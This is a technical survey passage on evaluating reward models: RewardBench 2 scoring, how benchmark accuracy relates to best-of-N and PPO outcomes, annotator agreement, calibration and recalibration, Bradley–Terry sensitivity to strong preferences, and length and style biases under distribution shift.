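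The Ties domain tests whether a predictor gives equally good answers similar scores. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The score depends partly on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct ones. A predictor that gives "red" 5 points, "green" 4.5 and "brown" 1 passes both tests. One that gives them 8, 4 and 3 also ranks "brown" last, but it fails the second test because "red" and "green" are 4 points apart while "green" and "brown" are only 1 point apart. In reinforcement learning, the gap between "red" and "green" would push the policy toward always answering "red".

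Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The 84.1% in the table was the highest score Malik and colleagues listed for models available in 2025. *Skill-RM* (2026) reported the same figure for the Skywork model in June, and 82.3% for an LLM judge with written grading criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had already reported a score above 84.1% in May, for a reward that combines written criteria, an overall grade and automatic checks.

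Small differences in average score between top models mean little. The average gives every domain equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. A rough calculation puts the sampling error of the Skywork model's average at about 2 points either way. The average also hides large differences between domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro trails by almost 5 points overall but leads by 12 in math, and the math lead matters more to someone training a math tutor.

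### From accuracy to better answers

Malik and colleagues then tested whether reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 are more useful in practice, starting with best-of-N selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is a strong result, but the setup favored it. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a correlation easier to find, and the team used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got too many of the 16 answers right for the choice to matter much.

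Benchmark accuracy had a weaker link with results from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The last two columns below use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

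| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 decent ones built on Tulu models | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy. Among the nine decent reward models, however, a 19-point gap in benchmark score had almost no effect on the trained policy, and the best policy came from the model with the second-lowest score. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 selection, but training with the highest-scoring one raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

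Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Their evidence comes from three reward models and one policy, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other models. The loss is striking because Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, which may contribute to the loss, but they did not test this explanation.

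Accuracy predicted usefulness better in the 2024 experiment behind Preference Proxy Evaluations. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models label pairs of a Llama model's answers, trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of labels with direct preference optimization, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena. After 12,190 votes, the best copy was rated 38 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies were no better than the original. Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena ratings best, and the benchmark as a whole had a correlation of 0.77 with them. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, possibly because all nine reward models already scored well on it.

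Frick and colleagues also found that a predictor's scores in its weaker categories correlated more strongly with the outcome than its average score did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. However, they compared many measures and categories using only nine policies, so some of the high correlations are probably due to chance.

The type of training may explain why accuracy predicted usefulness better here than with PPO. Direct preference optimization uses only the predictor's choice between two answers, and accuracy measures how often that choice is right. PPO also uses the size of the scores, and it needs scores for new answers as the policy changes.

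Other evidence is weaker. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) reports that, of two reward models, the one with higher benchmark accuracy trained the better search agent. Training with that model raised the share of the agent's attempts that earned a high rating from 19% to 40%, about 10 points more than training with the other. This fits the idea that accuracy helps when the benchmark closely matches the task, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

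*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests predictors on pairs in which both answers are good but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best predictor reached 76% accuracy in its best domain. Accuracy on the benchmark seems to be a less faithful guide to how a predictor will perform in practice than Ma and colleagues claim. Across six reward models, its rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older sets of personalized pairs had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14, but with only six models a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to rule out chance by the usual standard. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by pointing out that each model's accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs per domain. That makes each accuracy precise, but the correlations still come from only six models.

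### Why equal accuracy can give unequal training value

Two predictors can rank every test pair identically and still train very different policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why by working out which answers become more likely during training. In the simplest version of their model, every answer *y* has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and training changes that number at the rate

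$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

Here π(y) is the answer's current probability and V is the average reward of the policy's answers, so the bracket is the answer's advantage. The factor π(y) makes the probabilities of common answers rise or fall faster than those of rare ones.

A predictor therefore has to separate the policy's own samples. Suppose one predictor scores four samples at 2, 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them at 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the samples identically, but the second predictor's scores are 100 times closer to their average, so the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* As Shang and colleagues summarize it, low variance in the rewards makes the training objective nearly flat. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would help if the predictor compressed every difference equally. But a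 predictor may clearly separate a benchmark's answers, which in RewardBench 2 come from 20 different models and some human writers, and hardly separate samples from a single policy. GRPO's rescaling restores the size of the updates but also magnifies any noise in them.

The same formula shows that the effect of a wrong score depends on which answer receives it. For example, a policy might give the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time and bad answers otherwise. If their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the average is −0.62. The best answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, which is about 18 times as fast. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and training pushes the policy only very weakly toward the rare best answer.

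Now suppose the predictor wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer's logit starts to shrink, and only the best answer's grows. The error has helped. Shang and colleagues prove that the time it saves can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Effect | Error |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one, so the policy learns to give it |
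| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling score, so the policy stalls on it |
| Benign | The wrong score is below the policy's average, so training does not reinforce the answer |
| Benign | The policy almost never gives the misjudged answer |
| Beneficial | A common mediocre answer gets too low a score, so the policy does not stall on it |

The proof of the beneficial case assumes a single prompt, exact updates and answers with nothing in common. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the mediocre answer may help the model learn the best one. In a more realistic test, Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each rule could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could lead it to learn both. They also found cases where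 half credit worked and rewarding only full success failed, so the theory points to a risk but doesn't settle which reward to use.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use these results to adjust the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\big\}$$

where V̄(x) is the average score of answers sampled from the policy. Say that average is 3, and the predictor gives the better answer 1 and the worse answer 2. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would discourage both answers anyway. If the worse answer scored 4, both measures would count an error. The adjustment can be too forgiving, since it also excuses a predictor that gives an excellent answer a very low score. The result also depends on the policy, so a developer has to sample answers from each new policy and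 recalculate.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the best policies. Giving less weight to answers the policy rarely produces did not consistently help.

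Even so, the rank correlation with the training results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The 13 reward models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, so a lack of variety is not an obvious explanation for the low correlation. The stand-in for the true reward could explain it, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the trained policies instead. Accuracy, in either version, is therefore better for ruling out poor reward models for reinforcement learning than for choosing among good ones.

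### Testing on one's own prompts

A developer can also compare predictors by testing them against human votes on the kind of prompts expected in use. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed a predictor to grade 18 chatbots, so they tested two on human votes from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. One was Arena's in-house reward model, trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which averages 78.4% on RewardBench 2.

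| Domain | Pairs | In-house model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

On coding, the public model was barely better than chance, with a sampling error of about 7 points either way. It did worse on these pairs than its RewardBench 2 average would suggest, even though picking one of two answers should be easier than picking one of four. The in-house model had an advantage because its developers work at Arena and trained it on human preferences. That is a good reason to choose it for predicting Arena votes, but it does not show that the model would be better elsewhere.

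The choice of preference model changed the evaluation's results. When Li and colleagues ranked the chatbots on coding from predicted preferences alone, the in-house model's ranking correlated at 0.85 with Arena's public leaderboard, compared with 0.51 for the public model's. On everyday requests, the two models' rankings correlated at only 0.25 with each other.

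## Close and contested comparisons

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, no predictor can match all of them. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, even a perfect predictor that picks A will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. At best, it can report a probability near 60%, so that users know many people would choose B.

If *p* is the share of people who prefer the first answer in a pair, then across many pairs

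$$\text{best possible accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big], \qquad \text{agreement between two people} = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

A predictor that always sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as with the pair above, where the rates are 60% and 52%.

### How often people agree

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on about 320 test pairs. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that these pairs were unusually hard, since the model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

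Other projects measured higher agreement. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and in the 2023 MT-Bench experiments two people agreed on 81% of comparisons, excluding ties. For each rate, the two formulas above give a range for the best possible accuracy. The low end applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the high end applies if every pair is equally contested.

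| People compared | Agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, 2022 | 63% | 63–75% |
| InstructGPT labelers, 2022 | 73% | 73–84% |
| MT-Bench raters, 2023, ties excluded | 81% | 81–89% |

These ranges assume that both people come from the same population, which is doubtful for researchers and crowdworkers.

Low agreement can also come from carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a pair properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The share of labels favoring the first answer is then

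$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If 90% of careful people prefer an answer, and annotators are careful 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise, the answer gets 82% of the labels in a two-way comparison. A predictor that learns to output 82% matches its labels but understates the share of careful people who prefer the answer.

Checking annotators against an expert does not separate carelessness from honest disagreement, because the expert also has preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice. Someone who labels at random will contradict their earlier label half the time, while a careful person with unusual tastes will mostly repeat it. The test would not catch an annotator who uses a consistent shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer without reading either one.

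### Calibration

A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of the pairs it predicts at 80%, about 80% go the predicted way. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into *B* bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs:

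$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Suppose a predictor gives half its verdicts at 60% confidence and is right on 55% of them. It gives the other half at 90% confidence and is right on 75%. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 65%, and most of the error comes from the verdicts given at 90% confidence.

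A predictor can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If it gave every verdict with 65% confidence and was right 65% of the time, its error would be 0, but its confidence would not help anyone tell an easy pair from a hard one. The measured error also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

Errors on different kinds of prompt can cancel out too. Suppose a predictor is 70% confident on every pair in an equal mix of cooking and tax questions, and is right on 80% of the cooking pairs and 60% of the tax pairs. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the measured error is 0, although its confidence is off by 10 points on each topic. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with weather forecasts that are too high in one season and too low in another.

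### From the 2022 study to RewardBench 2

To test whether their predictors' scores could be trusted as rewards, Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by margin and checked whether accuracy followed the logistic curve, on which a margin of 1 corresponds to 73% accuracy. Predictors trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, as they were right a little more often than their margins implied.

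Bai and colleagues found that their preference model was less accurate when both answers scored highly. They give three possible reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. They did not determine how much each contributed. More data could help with the second, but the third might not be a fault, since a model that is right 55% of the time on pairs where it assigns a 55% probability to its choice is perfectly calibrated. As a policy improves, more of its answers fall in the range where the preference model is least accurate. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further training and recommended collecting new comparisons as the policy improved.

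The same Anthropic data later gave a much less reassuring result for a newer predictor. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ran two public reward models on 8,552 test pairs to see how often they predicted strong preferences. Their counts also allow a rough check of calibration:

| | Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model |
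|---|---|---|
| Pairs predicted with at least 90% confidence | 4,916 (57%) | 1,515 (18%) |
| Of these, pairs where the crowdworker agreed | 3,369 (69%) | 1,431 (94%) |

The Nvidia model was at least 90% confident on more than half the pairs and right on only 69% of those. These pairs alone add at least 0.12 to its calibration error. The much smaller OpenAssistant model did well, probably because its developers had trained it partly on Anthropic's comparisons. Nvidia trained its model on different data, so some of its apparent errors may reflect a different standard of what makes a good answer. Either way, its margins are not a reliable guide to the chance that one of these crowdworkers would agree.

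In 2026, Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted each model's four scores per prompt into four probabilities of being the best answer, leaving out the Ties domain because its prompts have several correct answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. A model's overall calibration was most closely related to its accuracy on Focus and Safety, and least closely to its accuracy on math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because an answer can be partly on topic or partly safe, so a model's confidence can vary with the degree, whereas one small slip makes a math answer wrong.

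These results call for caution for two reasons. First, RewardBench 2 mostly defines the right answer by a rule or a check, so it tests a predictor's confidence that an answer is correct, not its ability to predict how people would divide. Second, the paper may convert scores to probabilities incorrectly. Bradley–Terry scores need exponentiating first, so scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The printed formula instead divides each raw score by the sum of all four, which would give 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. With this formula, adding a constant to every score would also change the probabilities, although it changes no preference. The formula may just be a mistake in the write-up, but if the code follows it, the calibration figures mean little.

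### Leaving out ties and weak preferences

Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Forty prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. If the developer discards the ties, A gets 67% of the remaining votes. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, as in the 2017 robotics and Atari experiments, A gets 60%. A predictor trained without the ties therefore learns to assign a higher probability to A being preferred.

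Discarding weak preferences also usually inflates the majority's share. If 45 people clearly prefer A, 15 slightly prefer A, 25 slightly prefer B and 15 clearly prefer B, A wins 60% of all the votes but 75% of the clear ones. Discarding weak preferences can also shrink the majority's share. If the clear votes are evenly split and A's majority comes only from slight preferences, A's share falls from 60% to 50%.

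A calibration test will not reveal any of this if the test pairs went through the same filter. Bai and colleagues discarded near-equal comparisons, so the good calibration they report applies only to clearer preferences. A predictor can pass such a test and still be overconfident about what a typical user would choose if forced to pick.

Filtering changes measured agreement as well. The MT-Bench raters who agreed 81% of the time without ties agreed only 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible verdict. (Random guessing would also do worse with three options, so the drop overstates the extra disagreement.)

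### Divided people or an unsure predictor

Liu, Wang and colleagues give two very similar answers about the history of the bed as an example of a pair with no obvious winner. As with the Hawaii travel posts, a good predictor should output a probability near 50%.

A predictor that knew nothing about beds might also output 50%. Suppose a predictor outputs 50% for each of 1,000 pairs. People might be evenly split on every pair, in which case no predictor could do better. Or everyone might prefer the first answer in 500 pairs and the second in the other 500, in which case the predictor has learned none of these preferences. Calibration cannot distinguish the two cases if each pair has only one label, as is usual, because each answer would be preferred in about 500 pairs either way. A second label for each pair from a different person would distinguish them, because the two labels would agree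 about half the time in the first case and always in the second.

The same ambiguity affects claims about which datasets are contested. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and safety, are close to 50–50, while most pairs in Skywork's preference dataset have a clear winner. These estimates come from reward models, not repeated human votes. The PKU pairs may look contested partly because a 7-billion-parameter predictor could not tell the answers apart. The predictor had probably seen the Skywork pairs in training, which may be part of why they look clear.

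Halpern and colleagues (2025), as described by Thies and colleagues, try to predict how annotators will divide by training a group of reward functions to split in the same proportions. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, about 7 out of 10 reward functions should score A higher. A single Bradley–Terry model can also output 70%, but it scores responses on one scale for everyone, whereas separate functions can distinguish people who want short answers from people who want long ones.

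Even perfect pairwise probabilities can hide such groups. In an example adapted from Thies and colleagues, one population is split equally among all six possible rankings of answers A, B and C. In another, a third of people rank them A-B-C, a third rank them C-B-A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four rankings. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but in the second, only 17% of people put B last, while 42% put A last and 42% put C last. A developer who wanted to avoid answers that many people dislike would choose B, but the pairwise probabilities don't distinguish it from A or C.

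### How strong preferences can upset close ones

Close predictions can also be unstable because the Bradley–Terry model ties all its predictions together. Since margins add up, odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}$$

Xu and Kankanhalli point out that when preferences are strong, this makes some predictions very sensitive to others. If A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.02, a small change in the first probability changes the predicted probability that A beats C by about 22 times as much.

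One demonstration uses the Nvidia reward model and a prompt in which a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. In answer A, the assistant asks why the user wants to know. Answers B and C are both harmful, but C is much shorter than B, which is long. A second version of A adds a sentence in which the assistant says it isn't sure it wants to tell the user.

| Preference | Original A | Reworded A |
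|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9993 | 0.9820 |
| B over C | 0.0141 | 0.0141 |
| A over C | 0.9526 | 0.4378 |

The rewording barely changed the probability that A beats B, but it turned a confident preference for A over C into a slight preference for the harmful reply.

The first change, however, is larger than it looks. Going from 0.9993 to 0.9820 cuts the odds from about 1,430 to 1 to about 55 to 1, and lowers A's score by 3.3 points. That drop came from the network's strong response to one added sentence, not from the formula, and the comparison with B hid it because A was still far ahead. The researchers built this single example for the purpose, and they did not ask people which answers they preferred.

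More generally, training data provide little information about the size of large margins. If people chose A over B every time, the training loss would be 0.018 for a model that gave A a 0.982 probability of being chosen and 0.0007 for one that gave it 0.9993. Both losses are so small that training does little to move the model from one probability to the other, but which one it learns can determine which response scores higher in a closer comparison.

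Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and the researchers varied across datasets how often the second beat the third. No example compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes swung the model's preference between those two from near 0 to near 1. The swings were smaller when the first animal beat the second only half the time. But some large swings happened where the theory does not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the language model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

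As a remedy, the paper suggests weakening strong preferences or training on rankings of three or more answers. It shows that the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive than the probability of a pairwise preference. But rankings seem less promising than the paper claims, because the standard ranking model also gives each answer one score. When someone uses those scores to compare two answers, the odds multiply exactly as before.

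### Recalibration

A developer can correct a predictor's confidence without retraining it. In histogram binning, the developer collects labeled pairs that the predictor has not trained on, sorts them into bins by predicted probability, and replaces every probability in a bin with the share of its pairs whose label matched the predictor's pick. In the two-bin example above, 60% becomes 55% and 90% becomes 75%. The calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0, but the predictor picks the same answers and is still right 65% of the time. A developer who accepts only verdicts above 80% would have accepted half of all verdicts before the correction and would accept none after it.

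Liu, Wang and colleagues recalibrated reward models for the PKU and Skywork datasets in this way. They used half of each dataset to fit 30 bins with equal numbers of pairs. On the other half, the corrected probabilities matched the labels better than the original ones did. With about 1,400 pairs in each PKU bin, the corrected values have a sampling error of at most about 3 points either way. A developer with only 320 labeled pairs would have about 11 per bin and an error of up to 30 points, and so would need fewer bins. But fewer bins erase more detail, because all predictions in a bin get the same value.

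Histogram binning also doesn't correct errors that cancel out within a bin. In the cooking and tax example, the bin already averages 70%, so binning changes nothing. Separate bins for each topic would fix this, but they would need more labels and would only correct differences the developer has thought to look for. The correction is also only valid for the population and filtering rules that produced the labels, so bins fitted to crowdworkers' clear preferences can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would agree.

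The corrected probabilities may no longer fit a single score per answer. Suppose recalibration turns a margin of one point into 65% and a margin of two points into 75%. If A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, the corrected probability that A beats C is 75%, but two steps of 65% imply 78%. Training methods that work from pairwise differences, such as RLOO, can still use the corrected values, but those that need one reward per answer cannot use them directly.

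Some papers use "reward calibration" for a different operation. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces an answer's score with the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer that outscores 80 out of 100 gets 0.8. This conversion puts all prompts on the same scale, and in the paper's experiments, training on the converted scores matched or beat leading methods on ordinary win rates. But the conversion discards the size of the margins, so near-ties can influence the policy as much as clear preferences do, much as with GRPO's rescaling.

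## Comparisons unlike the training data

Developers usually test a preference model on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data. In 2022, for example, Bai and colleagues found good calibration on their own crowdworkers' judgments of their own models' answers. In use, the topics, writing styles and people's priorities differ, and the preference model may be less accurate.

### Three kinds of shift

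The probability that a particular labeled pair turns up in a dataset is a product of three factors:

$$P(x)\;\cdot\;P(y_1,y_2 \mid x)\;\cdot\;P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

A comparison can be out of distribution because the prompts that come up, the answers people compare, or the answers they prefer differ from those in the training data.

New prompts are the simplest case. A predictor that learned from summaries of English Reddit posts may have to judge summaries of French ones. The answers can also change while the prompts stay ordinary. In the election example, the question was a common one, but the human-written answers were unlike the model-written ones in the training data. (Reinforcement learning causes this kind of shift by itself, because the policy's answers change as it trains.)

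The standard for judging answers can change even if the prompt and both answers stay the same. If someone asks how to rob a bank, a rater who cares only about helpfulness may prefer a detailed plan, while one who cares about harm will prefer a refusal. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance when tested on the other. Chance is about 50%, so these models had learned preferences that the other standard reverses. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two.

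Training on more comparisons made under the old standard does not help with this last kind of shift, because it only increases the predictor's confidence in judgments that the new raters reject.

### How a predictor learns a shortcut

A predictor has no access to raters' reasons, so it learns whatever features of the text went with winning. Length is the best-studied example. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in six public datasets:

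| Dataset | Standard | Average length of preferred answer, in tokens | Preferred answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | 47 | 34% |

A predictor given only which answer is longer would learn from Anthropic's helpfulness data to score the longer answer 0.36 higher, which corresponds to a 59% probability that it is preferred (σ(0.36) ≈ 0.59). On RAIL, it would still assign the longer answer a 59% probability, but would be right only 34% of the time.

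Real predictors also use the content. If length adds 0.36 points to the longer answer's score, it changes the verdict only when the shorter answer's content is better by less than that. The bonus makes no difference on clear pairs and tends to help on close pairs from the same dataset, so a held-out test will not expose the shortcut, which fails when the longer answer is worse.

Agreement with the user can work the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preferences, and a preference model favored flattering answers over truthful ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the influence of formatting cues such as paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks.

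Researchers can test how much a preference model relies on one cue by changing only that cue in an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for example, pads a concise answer with redundant phrases, then compares the model's preference between both versions with people's. Retraining reward models on such pairs reduced the average mismatch with human preferences by 6.9%, a modest gain for a method aimed directly at the problem.

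Removing a cue such as length altogether can also cause errors, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested models on grade-school math problems, using concise solutions and versions rewritten to be at least two to three times as long. An older DeBERTa model chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 50% of the time when the correct one was concise and 84% of the time when it was verbose. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 85% and 71%. When the researchers suppressed the length signal inside the Skywork model, its accuracy on verbose solutions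 rose to 81%, with almost no loss of accuracy on concise ones. After the same change, the DeBERTa model scored 46% to 47% on both, which suggests that it had been relying on length and could not check the math.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

An early experiment separated the effects of new prompts and new answers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a small OpenAssistant reward model that had learned from English summaries. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results:

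| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy much more than translating the posts did, but this is not entirely reassuring about new prompts. When the researchers replaced the posts with random words, accuracy still fell less than they expected, so the model must have been judging the summaries largely without using the posts. Newer reward models do use the prompt, and one scored 98.4% on RewardBench 2's Focus questions, which shows this.

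LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the text gradually by inserting, deleting and replacing words. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell before confidence did, so the model was overconfident about mildly corrupted summaries. It was well calibrated on badly garbled ones, where both accuracy and confidence were low. Translated summaries behaved like text with about 15% of its words corrupted, a level at which the model was overconfident. The model is old and small, and random word changes are not a realistic shift, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that slightly unfamiliar answers can be more dangerous than obvious nonsense, because the model's confidence stays high after its accuracy has dropped.

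A much larger predictor made similar mistakes on fluent text. Bai and colleagues tested their 52-billion-parameter preference model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was right on 86% of them, compared with a reported human average of 75%, but it was confidently wrong on three. In each of these, the better answer was an admission of not knowing, and the worse answer was polished and thorough but misleading. The election pair was the most extreme.

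The standard for the better answer had probably shifted too. This test ranks an honest but useless answer above a misleading one, while crowdworkers who don't check facts may notice only that one answer looks useful. A developer who trusted the model whenever it was confident would have accepted all three wrong verdicts. However, some uncertainty scores, such as the one Xu, Lu and colleagues use, tend to rise on unfamiliar pairs.

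### When the wrong answer looks better

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a predictor prefers style to correctness. The benchmark starts with a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, math, code and safety. A language model then produced three versions of each answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine pairs per prompt. The styles match in three pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" pairs, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in three "hard" pairs.

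A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct answer to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a few words to the wrong answer then raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of four predictors. The last two rows come from Xu, Lu and colleagues.

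| Predictor | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues' pairwise model | 87.2 | 72.0 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted as a judge | 94.0 | 91.3 | 78.9 |

The Skywork model had the highest average of any reward model in the 2024 tests, but on the hard pairs it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 28.4% on hard math pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs, which implies an average of about 64% on the other two subjects. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the correct answer is the plainer one.

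The Skywork model also got a quarter of the pairs wrong when both answers had the same style, so style is only part of the problem. Liu, Yao and colleagues found something similar in a much larger Nvidia reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores for right and wrong answers were clearly separated on safety prompts but overlapped heavily in math and code. Scoring verbosity separately won't help a model find a mistake in a proof if it can't already find it.

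DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that reasons through a problem at length before giving a verdict. Its advantage over the pairwise model was largest in math, where such reasoning is most useful. Across all three difficulty levels, R1 scored 95.7% in math, against 59.5% for the pairwise model, while on safety the two were nearly equal, at 92.0% and 91.2%. R1's score still fell 15 points from the easy pairs to the hard ones, so reasoning reduced the influence of style but did not remove it.

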